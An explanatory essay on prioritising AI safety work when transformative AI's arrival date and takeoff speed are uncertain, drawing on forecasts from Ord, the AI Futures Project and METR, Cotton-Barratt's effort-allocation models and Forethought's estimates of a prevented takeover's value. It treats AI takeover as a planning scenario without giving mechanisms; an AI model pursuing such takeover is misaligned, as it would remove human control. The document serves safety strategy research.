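# Which AI safety efforts keep their value whether advanced AI comes soon or late, fast or gradually

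## Arrival dates, takeoff speeds and what "robust" means

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, through technical research, company policy, law and training people to do this work. These efforts take different amounts of time to have an effect. A programme that trains students in safety research produces its first working researchers in about three years. An AI company's rule, such as one requiring an outside team to test every new model before release, can take effect next month. If AI transforms the world in eighteen months, the students will still be studying, and the company rule will be one of the few protections in force. If the change takes twenty years, the former students may be running laboratories and government offices, while the company may have dropped its rule or gone bankrupt.

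Nobody knows which of these futures is coming, so people who fund or do this work look for efforts that keep their value whichever one comes. Comparing efforts on this basis requires defining a few terms.

*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on catastrophic risks, gives some examples of this threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could happen years apart. Ord accepts this vagueness because he wants a deadline for planning. Most plans need to produce results before that point, and he expects heavy disruption to any that would produce them later.

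A *timeline*, or arrival date, is how long it takes until transformative AI exists. A probability distribution over years expresses it better than a single date. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability, which takes days to months in a fast takeoff and years to decades in a slow one. Early or late arrival can combine with fast or slow takeoff, giving four cases. For example, AI could arrive late and then improve suddenly, or arrive early and improve gradually over a decade. In the early, slow case, the student programme regains some of its value because its graduates start work while the systems are still improving.

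### How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. Ord forecasts transformative AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a narrower milestone inside AI companies in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group revised its numbers slightly in August, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised them sharply on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The table also includes two forecasts that Ord cites, from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, and from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

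| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (Forethought) | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Patel | AI that learns on the job as well as a human does, in any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
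| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, April 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
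| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI starts in roughly 2029, so he gives about a 10% chance that it arrives before then and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval ends.

Larger groups are no closer to agreement. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. He describes the community's current estimate as still very broad. He also cites surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The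 forecast time shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, but the 80% intervals of the pooled answers still ran from years to centuries.

The forecasts in the table differ partly because they are forecasts of different things. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), separates the time until a system has certain capabilities from the time until AI runs AI research without people, until it has some effect in the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. A company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 while the economy outside looked much as before, and takeoff speed would determine how long that lasted.

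Unlike Ord, the AI Futures forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A treaty or a long pause would push the real date past the AI Futures dates without proving those forecasts wrong.

Even so, definitions and conditions explain only part of the gap. An AI better than top experts at virtually everything would probably cross Ord's threshold soon after it existed, unless people were very slow to use it. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that such an AI will exist before 2028, while Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2029. Most of the difference comes from evidence that appeared after Ord wrote.

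That evidence came from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They concluded that its AI development, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models. METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI assistance alone now multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive distribution. They then used several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

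This is a large revision to base mainly on one report, and outsiders cannot check that report properly because, as Mother Jones notes, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates is right but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

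There is also contrary evidence from other companies. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success in real internal work grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's task-length chart would predict. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the only company METR's November estimate covers. The two could both be right, because Naam measures the length of messy real tasks and METR measures the pace of gains on clean tests. If they are, AI might greatly speed up the tidy parts of research while people still slow down the rest.

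Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a good reason to move some probability to earlier arrival dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are much weaker evidence on whether the last obstacles to transformative AI will take two years or twenty to overcome.

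### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts about when advanced AI will arrive is a broad probability distribution that gives real weight both to arrival within a few years and to arrival decades away. He thinks most people should not take a side in the usual debate between "short" and "long" timelines.

He gives two reasons for this. First, well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to believe that the others are very unlikely to be closer to the truth. Second, the experts' own distributions are broad, even when the public associates them with a single year. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030,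 and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord then divides the same forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. A planner who treated the most likely term as certain would ignore 65% of the probability. Naming a single year also misleads listeners, who hear "four years" as "between three and five" and will dismiss the forecaster if the year passes without the prediction coming true.

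The argument from disagreement is the weaker of the two because it gives every expert about the same weight. If one camp has a better record or has seen newer evidence, it deserves more weight, and the distribution should shift and perhaps narrow. November's revision is an example, since someone who trusts the AI Futures team over other forecasters will not end up with Ord's median. But the practical conclusion depends less on this weighting than the exact curve does. Even the most alarming numbers in the table, a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, leave a 35–65% chance that it comes later or never, though much of that remainder may fall in the next few years. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback.

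Ord warns against picking whichever credible date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably will not clear until events are already under way.

If advanced AI arrives late, safety efforts will also have to work in a different world. According to Ord, by 2035 different companies may lead AI, the United States will be two administrations further on, China may have built its own chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. An effort that depends on today's companies and officials loses value as these changes happen, even if it achieved what its founders wanted in its first year. Someone can still accept Ord's distribution and choose to work on early arrival, because they think effort makes more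 difference in that case.

### Three tests of robustness

Loosely, an effort is robust if it keeps a worthwhile share of its value in all four combinations of arrival and takeoff. People often mean something more exact by the word, but they don't all mean the same thing. Here $V(a,s)$ is the difference that effort $a$ makes in scenario $s$, compared with not making the effort, and $p(s)$ is the probability of that scenario.

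- *Positive value in every scenario.* $V(a,s) > 0$ for every $s$. The effort always helps at least a little.
- *Highest expected value.* Of the efforts available, $a$ has the largest $\sum_s p(s)\,V(a,s)$, the average of its values weighted by probability.
- *Smallest worst-case regret.* Regret in a scenario is the gap between the best available effort $b$ and the chosen one, $\max_b V(b,s) - V(a,s)$. The effort passes if its largest regret in any scenario is smaller than that of every alternative.

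An effort can pass one test and fail another because a large gain in one scenario can offset a zero in another when the test averages across scenarios, but not when it counts each scenario separately. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the choice is between the student programme, the company rule and a public set of safety tests that any developer can use.

| | Early, fast | Early, slow | Late, fast | Late, slow | Largest regret |
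|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student programme | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Company rule | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Public safety tests | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

If all four scenarios are equally likely, the student programme has the highest expected value, 4.75, against 4.25 for the public tests and 2.5 for the company rule. But it achieves nothing in the early, fast scenario, so it fails the requirement of positive value in every scenario. The public tests have the smallest worst-case regret, though they aren't the best choice in any scenario. If the probability of early arrival rises from 50% to 80%, and fast and slow takeoff remain equally likely whether arrival is early or late, the company rule has the highest expected value, 3.4, and the student programme drops to 2.2, while the regrets stay the same.

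Each test has a practical weakness. Requiring positive value in every scenario is too weak a test, since a leaflet that helps one person slightly in each would pass, so the loose definition asks for a worthwhile share. Expected value depends on the probabilities of different arrival dates, and experts' estimates of those dates are decades apart. The regret test doesn't use probabilities, so a very unlikely scenario can decide the result. Its answer can also change when someone adds another option to the list.

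Ord reasons by expected value. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He admits he would regret writing it if AI did come first, but he doesn't treat this as a reason to drop the book. The same book could fail a test that requires positive value in every scenario.

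Real efforts do not come with numbers attached, but three questions go a long way towards placing them in such a table:

1. How long is the payoff delay, the time between starting the effort and its first useful result?
2. Does the value then grow or decay?
3. Does the effort need a slow takeoff to work?

The student programme takes about three years to become useful, but its value can then grow for decades as graduates train others. The company rule becomes useful after a month, then loses value as staff leave, competitors put pressure on the company and the models become too capable for the tests. The effect of takeoff speed is less obvious. If the outside team needs six weeks to test a model, the rule works while the company releases a new one every few months. But if the company's systems improve drastically within six weeks, the team is testing a model that has already been replaced,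 and the rule protects people only if the company is willing to stop and wait.

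## How an unknown arrival date changes the value of work done now

Someone with a year to give to AI safety can spend it on research now, save it for research in ten years, or use it to recruit others to do the research. Which choice helps most depends on when transformative AI arrives. In 2014 Ord set out the main considerations in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. His subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, and AI was his main example.

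### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

The case for waiting rests on what Ord calls nearsightedness. Work on a distant problem is often misdirected because nobody can yet see the problem clearly. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. At the end she may learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had picked an unimportant part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem without her, or that regulation mattered more. She could have chosen her work better if she had started later.

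Four effects instead favor doing work earlier. One is course setting, or changing the direction of a whole effort. Suppose a community is training specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. Each year adds more people with the wrong training, so finding the mistake in the second year prevents more misdirected training than finding it in the tenth.

Self-improvement is also more valuable when it comes early. Someone who earns a degree at 22 can use it for a whole career, rather than for only the last ten years, as they would if they earned it at 55. Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord thinks it is particularly important to reduce the chance that an organisation or movement collapses.

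Investment and recruitment can both turn labour now into more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year after inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can do much better for a while. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and recruiting too quickly can change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

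The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth storey before they finish the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety needs a long chain of discoveries, hiring hundreds of researchers at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this effect because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he was planning for decades.

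He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. So he advised people to spend the next decade mostly on recruiting, gathering money and influence, and working out priorities, and to leave most specialist research for later. He allowed for some early research that would help find out whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the subject, or give a young movement something concrete to show donors.

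This advice depended on advanced AI being decades away. Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median year for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, then 25 and 35 years away. His own median is now 2038, twelve years from 2026. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing distant risks, is now a much weaker reason to put off research meant for AI that arrives early, because researchers can study systems that probably resemble the ones that will matter. It is still a reason to put off research meant for AI that arrives in 2045.

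### Why an extra researcher may matter more if AI comes soon

In his essay, Ord mostly assumed that the deadline was roughly known. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what changes when the deadline is uncertain. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra person makes more difference. Ord accepted the point and added a note to his essay describing early research as a hedge against AI arriving sooner than expected.

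To put numbers on this, Cotton-Barratt needed to know how quickly the returns to extra work fall. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, he derives this from our ignorance of how hard a problem is. Planners can estimate the cost of giving every child a laptop fairly well, but for an economical fusion reactor or a precise description of human values, even the number of zeros is uncertain. He assumes that such a problem has a difficulty $D$, and that people solve it only when their total effort reaches $D$. As a rough test of deep ignorance, no tenfold range should have more than about a 30% chance of containing $D$.

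The simplest distribution that fits gives every tenfold range the same probability, between a lowest plausible difficulty $D_{\min}$ and a highest one $D_{\max}$. The chance of success with total effort $x$ is then

$$P(x)=\frac{\ln(x/D_{\min})}{\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})}$$

and the gain from one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve:

$$\frac{dP}{dx}=\frac{1}{x\,\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})}$$

The logarithm in the second formula is a constant, so the value of extra work is proportional to $1/x$. Suppose a problem could need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance that the amount needed falls in each of the four tenfold ranges. Going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years takes 900 researcher-years and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The next 25 points take another 9,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points after the first 100 and about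 0.011 points after the first 1,000.

Here $x$ is all the effort people will have put in by the deadline, including work not yet done, so the arrival date matters. A researcher working today on a problem with a 2060 deadline adds to everything others will do before then.

Cotton-Barratt also tried a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties, and got the same $1/x$ pattern for a problem that people have so far failed to solve. Cotton-Barratt later extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields.

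The 2015 paper compares two cases. *Soon* ($S$) means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and *later* ($L$) means that it arrives 20 to 70 years out. The value $v$ of an extra unit of work aimed at either case depends on the probability $p$ of that case, on the relevance $n$ of work done now compared with work done just before AI arrives (which is where nearsightedness comes in), and on the total effort $r$ that the problem will receive:

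$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were that advanced AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that work for an early arrival was 1.5 times as relevant as work for a later one, and that work for a later arrival would receive ten times as much total effort. Multiplying these ratios gives $0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$, so an extra unit of work for an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one for a later arrival, even though a later arrival was between four and five times as likely.

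Because total effort $r$ is itself uncertain, Cotton-Barratt prefers to average $1/r$ instead of $r$. Suppose the soon problem will get either 100 or 1,900 researcher-years, with equal probability. The average is 1,000, but extra work is as valuable as if the total were certain to be 190, because it does much more good if the total is only 100.

### The growth model and the spread of the estimates

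This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt didn't believe. Good papers attract students, who write more papers. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that all work on a problem grows exponentially from the work already done.

Let $h$ be the total work so far and $g$ its growth rate. After $T$ years the total is $he^{gT}$. One extra unit today raises this to $(h+1)e^{gT}$, which adds $\ln\frac{h+1}{h}$, or about $1/h$, to the logarithm of total effort. The deadline $T$ has dropped out. Work for a late deadline no longer suffers from being a small part of a large total, because it has helped to create that total. The comparison becomes

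$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}$$

The researchers' median estimate was that three times as much past work had gone into preparing for AI that arrives later as for AI that arrives soon. This gives $0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$, so work on later arrival is now worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The growth model assumes that a field never stops growing exponentially, which favours later scenarios. His inputs were also weakly supported. Eight colleagues estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other quantities without one. The next table changes one estimate at a time across its published range and keeps the others at their medians. Results above 1 favour soon scenarios.

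| Estimate | Median | Range | Direct model (3.3 at the medians) | Growth model (0.66 at the medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 25.5 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Relevance, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | not used |
| Total effort, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | not used |
| Past effort, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 to 10 | not used | 0.22 to 2.2 |
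| All at their extremes | | | 0.12 to 153 | 0.17 to 17 |

In the direct model, only the estimate of total effort can reverse the answer by itself, while in the growth model either estimate can. The extreme values may not all have come from one researcher, but Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might turn a definite preference for work aimed at AI arriving soon into a definite preference for work aimed at it arriving later. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity of one kind often beats an ordinary one of the other. He also saw a weak case for moving more effort towards the early case, and thought that work for the later case should mainly try to attract more people.

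His "soon" ran until 2035 and his "later" until 2085, so AI that arrived in 2034 would have counted as "soon", though many people now would call that a medium timeline. The cut-off was a judgement about where useful strategies start to differ, and the formula works equally well with another one. With a cut-off five years from now, Ord's forecast of a 1 in 5 chance gives a probability ratio of 0.25, very close to the old median. With the cut-off still at 20 years, Ord's forecast makes "soon" more likely than "later", and even the growth model favours "soon" by more than 3 to 1 with the old estimate of past effort. That estimate describes the tiny field of 2015, however, so it needs checking before anyone reuses it.

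### When the logarithm misleads

Cotton-Barratt admits that the results of both models depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If success instead rose with the square root of total effort, ten times as much effort would cut the value of extra work by a factor of 3.2 rather than 10. The direct model's result would drop from 3.3 to 1.04, which is practically a tie.

A worse problem arises when a task requires a minimum amount of work. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work, so it can't succeed with fewer than 1,000 units. If AI arrives early enough to leave time for only 500, one extra unit achieves nothing, even though $1/x$ is large. Steps that must be done in sequence have the same effect. If ten such steps take a year each and AI arrives in three years, more staff won't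 help. So early arrival gives effort more leverage only on problems that people have a real chance of solving in the time available.

In the online discussion of Ord's 2026 Forethought essay, one reader objects that the shorter the time left, the less likely alignment research is to succeed, so more people should try to lengthen that time, for example by working for a pause. The reader adds that researchers on other AI problems rarely ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came early. Neither of Cotton-Barratt's models can be used to assess a pause, because in both, safety work cannot change the arrival date.

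### What a prevented takeover is worth in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Cotton-Barratt's models also give the same value to averting a catastrophe whenever it would have happened. Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* drops this assumption and compares scenarios in which AI companies fully automate their own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

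In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds transformative AI, in a world much like today's, with no binding international agreement on the technology. By 2035 China has a substantial chance of leading, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. In these later scenarios, society also has 8 or 18 more years to learn how to handle advanced AI.

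The note separates two ways of making a difference. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and let $V$ be the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (the future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future).

- *Preventing takeover* raises $P$, and is worth $\Delta P \times V$. Research on keeping AI systems under control is an example.
- *Improving the future without takeover* raises $V$, and is worth $P \times \Delta V$. Examples are stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup, or helping the public to reason well.

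Someone who prevents a takeover therefore achieves less if a coup is likely to follow. To estimate $V$, the two authors, Mia and Will, each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that people have avoided a takeover and all the failures in the rows above. The table gives Mia's figure first and Will's second.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
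| No extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough power for people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No serious failure to reflect on values or to bargain between them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
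| Published value of the future, $V$ | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia estimates that the future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and Will estimates 1.54 times. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.29 points in 2027 on Mia's figures, or 1.54 points on Will's. The future without takeover is also worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, by a factor of 1.93 for Mia and 1.58 for Will. Mia's 1.93 looks too high, because her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting the product would lower the ratio to about 1.75.

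The authors' main explanation is that a 2027 arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely, while a 2045 arrival gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. But between 2027 and 2035, the row on concentration of power raises $V$ by only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will, less than a fifth of each total gain. Most of the gain comes from the rows on values and reflection. The authors expect milder concentrations of power to affect those rows too, but Mia calls her numbers there "illegible guesses". Their estimates of the chance of good enough values also differ widely, at 57% and 16% for 2027, so the similarity of their ratios is little reason for confidence.

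They put little weight on their numbers. Before the exercise, they had expected later arrival to mean a better future. Afterwards they wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They want readers to keep the structure of the argument, which is that reducing takeover risk is worth more when the future it protects is better.

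### Different advice for workers and funders

Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation of AI research comes in two to ten years. It advises experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately to focus on the early end of that range. They could plausibly reduce risk by 30 to 50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one, enough to offset the difference in $V$.

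Funders get the opposite advice, which is to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and a donor with tens of billions of dollars couldn't usefully spend it all before then, because new organisations need staff and staff need training. With more time, a funder can build organisations gradually and may also be able to pay for human-level AI labour, partly because the authors expect a late arrival to bring a slower takeoff.

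Money can also grow in the meantime. The Effective Altruism Forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, includes growth figures for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money and supports much AI safety work. Benjamin Todd estimated that its membership grew by 10 to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Its committed funds grew by 24% a year up to 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Between 2027 and 2035, resources would slightly more than double at 10% annual growth and grow sixfold at 25%.

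This growth is a weaker argument for focusing on late arrival than it seems. Under logarithmic returns, if a donor's fund and everyone else's effort both grow sixfold, the donor can buy six times as much work, but each unit does a sixth of the good. The donor gains only if the fund grows faster than everyone else's effort, or if they find uses for the money that don't exist today. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to spend much more on takeover risk if they have longer to notice it, which would reduce the value of any one donor's contribution.

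For work on improving the future without takeover, the note tentatively recommends aiming at 2045. This work only matters if people avoid a takeover, which the authors think is more likely with longer to prepare. However, avoiding takeover might be easier sooner, because current AI systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, while a later system might come from a less safe method. The authors are also unsure whether $\Delta V$ is larger in 2045. Researchers would understand the problems better by then, but they might have lost the access they now have to the people who run AI projects, especially if governments or China had taken the lead.

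### Ord's discount for a five-year project

A person choosing a project also has to allow for the chance that AI arrives before the project is finished. By the reasoning Ord applied to his book in the Forethought essay, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value, so it has to be only $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as good as a project with immediate benefits to be equally worthwhile. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he allows that the loss might be 50%, in which case the slow project would have to be twice as good. He thinks either loss is easy to accept when the slow project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

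Ord expects more people to work on AI safety and policy later, so direct work gets an extra multiplier now, while the field is more neglected. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The multiplier corresponds to the total-effort term in Cotton-Barratt's model. If direct work now is worth three times as much as the same work in five years, a five-year project with an 80% chance of finishing in time has to be 3.75 times as good as the direct work, before these adjustments, to match it. With a 50% chance, it has to be 6 times as good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after all these corrections, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

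The most favourable evidence for slow projects comes from Ord's own life. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to give away part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons that together they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. He also points to AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to start as a field ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. But these are selected successes, and an estimate of what a new organisation or field will achieve has to include the ones that failed.

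The factor of 0.8 fits only a project that delivers all its value at the five-year mark, and most slow projects deliver it gradually. Suppose a project's benefits come evenly between its fifth and twelfth years, while the chance that transformative AI has already arrived rises steadily from 20% to 50%, which matches Ord's median of 2038. The project then keeps about 65% of its value. This share depends heavily on the forecast used. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. If such AI made a five-year project's results useless, the project would keep less than 65% of its value at best and less than 35% at worst.

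Fear of regret can distort the choice in both directions. Ord sets aside the regret of finishing a project too late. Eleven years earlier, Cotton-Barratt described the opposite fear, of preparing for an early arrival that doesn't happen. A 1% chance that AI comes soon may well justify some work, but 99% of the time the worker will look foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably seem like a waste.

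### Work that helps at more than one date

In Cotton-Barratt's models, each piece of work is meant for either early or late arrival and has no value in the other case. Another reader in the discussion of the Forethought essay disagrees, and thinks this simplification undervalues work for early arrival. This reader sees a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and expects work for early dates to stay useful if AI comes late, while work for late dates helps less if AI comes early. The reader also thinks early scenarios are riskier, and easier to plan for because less will have changed.

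Work aimed at AI arriving soon can be as valuable as work aimed at a later arrival, even if only part of its benefit carries over when AI comes later. In the growth model, work for later is worth 1 and work for soon is worth 0.66. The two are equal if work for soon also does 34% as much good as the specialised work when AI comes later. This assumes that work for later is useless if AI comes soon. If it had some use in that case, the share needed would be higher than 34%.

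Work aimed at an early arrival varies in how much value it keeps if AI takes longer. Forethought notes that direct research for early scenarios also builds a community of researchers, who can move on to other problems if there is more time. A detailed plan that uses only the safety techniques available today will become outdated much sooner. Shares in today's leading AI companies may be worth little if a crash comes or rivals overtake them. Outreach to school pupils and support for candidates in junior political offices, by contrast, do little if AI arrives in 2027, because the people they help won't yet have much influence.

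Work that prepares for AI to arrive early can also do harm later. Cotton-Barratt warns that if its supporters announce that AI is coming soon and it doesn't, they may look silly and find it harder to win attention for AI that arrives later. He thinks they can guard against this. A researcher can prepare for AI in 2028 while saying publicly that it will probably take longer.

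## What takeoff speed changes

Takeoff speed determines how long people can still prepare after AI reaches roughly human level. A year of work in that period could be worth several years of work now, because researchers could study the real systems. But in a fast takeoff, the period might last only a few weeks.

### Pushing for a slow takeoff, preparing for a fast one

In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should use any influence they have to slow takeoff, but that the technical safety research they do today should assume a fast one.

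They prefer a slow takeoff mainly because of the work it would attract. Once researchers could see what kind of system they were dealing with, their work might become several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to the level of concern about climate change, and bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as people had done until then. They also think rival developers would have time to catch up, which would keep power more evenly spread, but they aren't sure this would be good overall.

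A little algebra shows why the two conclusions are compatible. Let $p$ be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let $G_F$ and $G_S$ be the chances of a good outcome in a fast and a slow takeoff. The overall chance of a good outcome is

$$p\,G_F+(1-p)\,G_S$$

Let $p$ be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let $G_F$ and $G_S$ be how good we expect the outcome to be if takeoff is fast or slow. Lowering $p$ by $\Delta p$ improves the expected outcome by $\Delta p\,(G_S-G_F)$. Research improves it by $p\,\Delta G_F$ if it helps in a fast takeoff, or by $(1-p)\,\Delta G_S$ if it helps in a slow one. Many researchers would join the field during a slow takeoff, which makes $G_S$ high and is a reason to steer towards a slow takeoff, but also makes $\Delta G_S$ small, because one more researcher today adds little to such a large total.

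Suppose a slow takeoff is nine times as likely as a fast one but would attract 100 times as much work. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work, as in Cotton-Barratt's direct model, a year of research does 100 times as much good in the fast case. Aiming that research at a fast takeoff is worth about 11 times as much as aiming it at a slow one ($0.1 \times 1$ against $0.9 \times 0.01$). The two would be equally valuable if the chance of a fast takeoff were about 1%.

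The conclusions do conflict when one project affects both the speed and the danger of takeoff. The paper's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would probably be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal design, so it would be bad to have in a fast takeoff. But an AI that nobody can understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. The paper suggests this might be a reason to prefer neuromorphic AI. It also warns that safety researchers who draw attention to the power of self-improving AI could encourage people to build it.

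The estimate of hundreds of times more work assumes that gradual change will alarm people, but they might get used to it. Each new system that causes no disaster makes warnings sound less credible, and businesses that depend on AI will resist limits on it. If a slow takeoff attracted only 10 times as much work in the example above, aiming research at a fast takeoff would be worth 1.1 times as much as aiming it at a slow one.

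### Who does the research, and whether it can wait

Takeoff speed also affects who will do the safety research. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that in a fast takeoff, the risk never becomes much more obvious than it is now. The people who already worry about existential risk will therefore do most of the alignment research, and can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same faults first, and the companies that build them do much of the research. To contribute, other researchers have to predict which parts of the problem the companies will neglect.

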